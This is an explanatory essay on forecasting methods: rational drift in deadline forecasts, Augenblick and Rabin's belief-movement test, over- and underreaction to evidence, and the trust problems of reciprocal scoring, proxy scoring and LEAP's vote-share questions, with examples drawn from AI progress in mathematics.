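A rational forecast can still drift steadily in one direction, especially on questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, as *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) explains. The event with a 30% chance over ten years has a 3.5% chance of happening in the first year, which would raise the forecast to 100%. If it doesn't happen that year, the forecast should fall to 27.5%, because less time remains. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by probability, is still 30%, but in 96.5% of cases an observer sees a predictable fall.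 A market price that falls every month without a breakthrough may therefore be rational.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a better test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast's probability. They measure uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, total movement until the question resolves should on average equal the initial uncertainty.

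Their example is a forecast of the chance that two fair coins will both land heads. The forecast begins at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. There are four equally likely sequences:

| Coins | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

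The average movement is 3/16, as it should be. Someone whose forecasts consistently move more than this is changing their mind without learning enough to justify it.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% too much. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount, after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

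The test has little power for unlikely breakthroughs. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only for data with a total movement of at least 3. A question that starts at 3% should produce movement of only 0.029 on average, so reaching that total would take about 100 such questions. They also show that no single series of very small movements can prove a forecaster irrational, so someone who leaves a forecast at 3% for years will never fail the test on that question alone.

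Large swings can also be rational. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's stricter cutoff for rejecting rationality is a total movement of 2.69. A swing of 20 points adds 0.04, so it would take 68 of them to pass the cutoff. Manifold's price for Olympiad gold in 2025 swung widely for more than three years, but a few large jumps don't prove that the traders overreacted.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested directly for delay in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If forecasters absorbed news too slowly, a rise in the forecast one day would tend to be followed by another the next day. Instead, rises tended to be followed by falls, which the author attributed to noise. But a test of daily changes can't easily detect forecasters who take a year to accept that AI has improved, as seems to have happened with forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis.

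*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests that people can overreact and underreact to evidence on the same question. In an experiment, 500 people received evidence of 16 different strengths. They treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, but reacted too little to strong evidence. Prices in sports betting and stock-index options followed a matching pattern, moving too much when resolution was far away and too little when it was close.

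The fitted curve implies that people multiply the odds by about 7.6 when the evidence should lead them to multiply by 20. The curve may help explain why contracts on the next Millennium Prize jumped after an essay and a lecture, while the Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis moved too little after AI solved Navier–Stokes. But these are only two cases, and small markets jump for many other reasons.

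### Judging people by their short-range forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute examined whether people's accuracy over a year or two could help show whose forecasts for dates such as 2050 to trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the Persuasion Tournament's 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-run dangers, such as the risk of human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

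This means the accurate forecasters were not concentrated on one side of the debate about long-run risk. Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions, but those haven't resolved, so nobody knows who was right. The measure of skill was also rough, because it used only 38 questions and many were easy. Luck must have influenced the rankings, which would hide any weak relationship between accuracy and views on long-run risk.

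The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if it happens, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 if it doesn't.

A short-range question is more useful for judging long-range forecasts if it depends on the same causes. How well people forecast next year's progress in AI mathematics should be better evidence about their P versus NP forecasts than how well they forecast elections. But questions that share causes are also correlated with one another, so a year of them may provide only one or two independent tests.

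### Scoring forecasters against each other

Researchers can also score forecasters before questions settle by comparing their answers with other people's. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median answer. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

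They tested a version of this with 1,284 people recruited online and 17 superforecasters. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly told the online participants that they would win prizes for matching the real results, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery:

| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
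|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Scored on real results | 423 | −0.53 |
| Scored on the panel's answers | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters, scored on real results | 17 | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations, and zero is the lottery group's average. People scored against the panel did as well as those scored on real results, and better than those in the lottery. When the researchers compared the full ranges people gave instead of only their middle estimates, those scored on real results did slightly better.

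The promise of a score can make people try harder even when the score doesn't depend on the outcome. But the experiment covered less than four weeks, and its subjects had plenty of recent data. For an AI breakthrough decades away, the panel may be badly wrong.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge several ways in which the method can fail. Everyone might give the same lazy answer, because nobody gains by being the only one to do the research. People on opposite teams might secretly agree on their answers. Someone with private information might ignore it because the other team doesn't have it. They suggest using large teams to address the last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

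That argument doesn't work for a secret inside an AI laboratory. If only a few employees know that a model has made a breakthrough, the chance that an outsider on the other team knows is close to zero, however large the team. A forecaster who did know would score better by leaving it out of the forecast.

The deeper problem is that forecasters may all make the same mistake. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a related method, proxy scoring, which applies an ordinary scoring rule but replaces the unknown outcome with an estimate based on the crowd's own answers. One recommended estimate is the crowd's average, moved further from 50%. The method works if that estimate is unbiased, but a shared mistake would bias it.

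Suppose the crowd's estimate is 5% and the true probability is 30%. Under proxy scoring, which compares forecasts with the crowd's estimate, someone who answers 5% gets a perfect score, while someone who answers 30% gets a squared error of 0.0625. Against real outcomes, the 30% forecast would do better, with an average Brier score of 0.21 compared with 0.27 (lower is better). If most forecasters judged AI by the pace of human mathematicians, proxy scoring would have rewarded them for agreeing with one another.

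In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using such scores alongside ordinary ones. This seems sensible because agreement with careful forecasters may help identify people who do their research, but it can't show that the whole group is well calibrated.

### When a predicted vote looks like a probability

LEAP had a different problem when it asked experts to predict the panel's own opinion. Its report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario, which includes new cures for cancer, by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for what had happened, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes rather than a probability.

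The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the chance the expert gives to rapid progress. If the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 10% to choose it otherwise, an answer of 23% implies a 16% chance of rapid progress. If the expert instead expects 20% to choose it after slower progress, the same answer implies a chance of only 4%.

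The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the expert in the first case sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. Under LEAP's rule, which squares the errors, the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible vote shares, or 26%. Under a rule based on unsquared errors, the best answer would be 10%, the share in the more likely case. Few people are likely to work this out during a long survey, and at least one respondent later said they had misread the question.

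The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake, which affected one of the report's 18 questions. LEAP's forecasts for the Millennium problems really are probabilities of an event. The researchers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's answers and score the forecasts. One solution would be to ask experts for both their own probability and the vote they expect, but score only the vote prediction.
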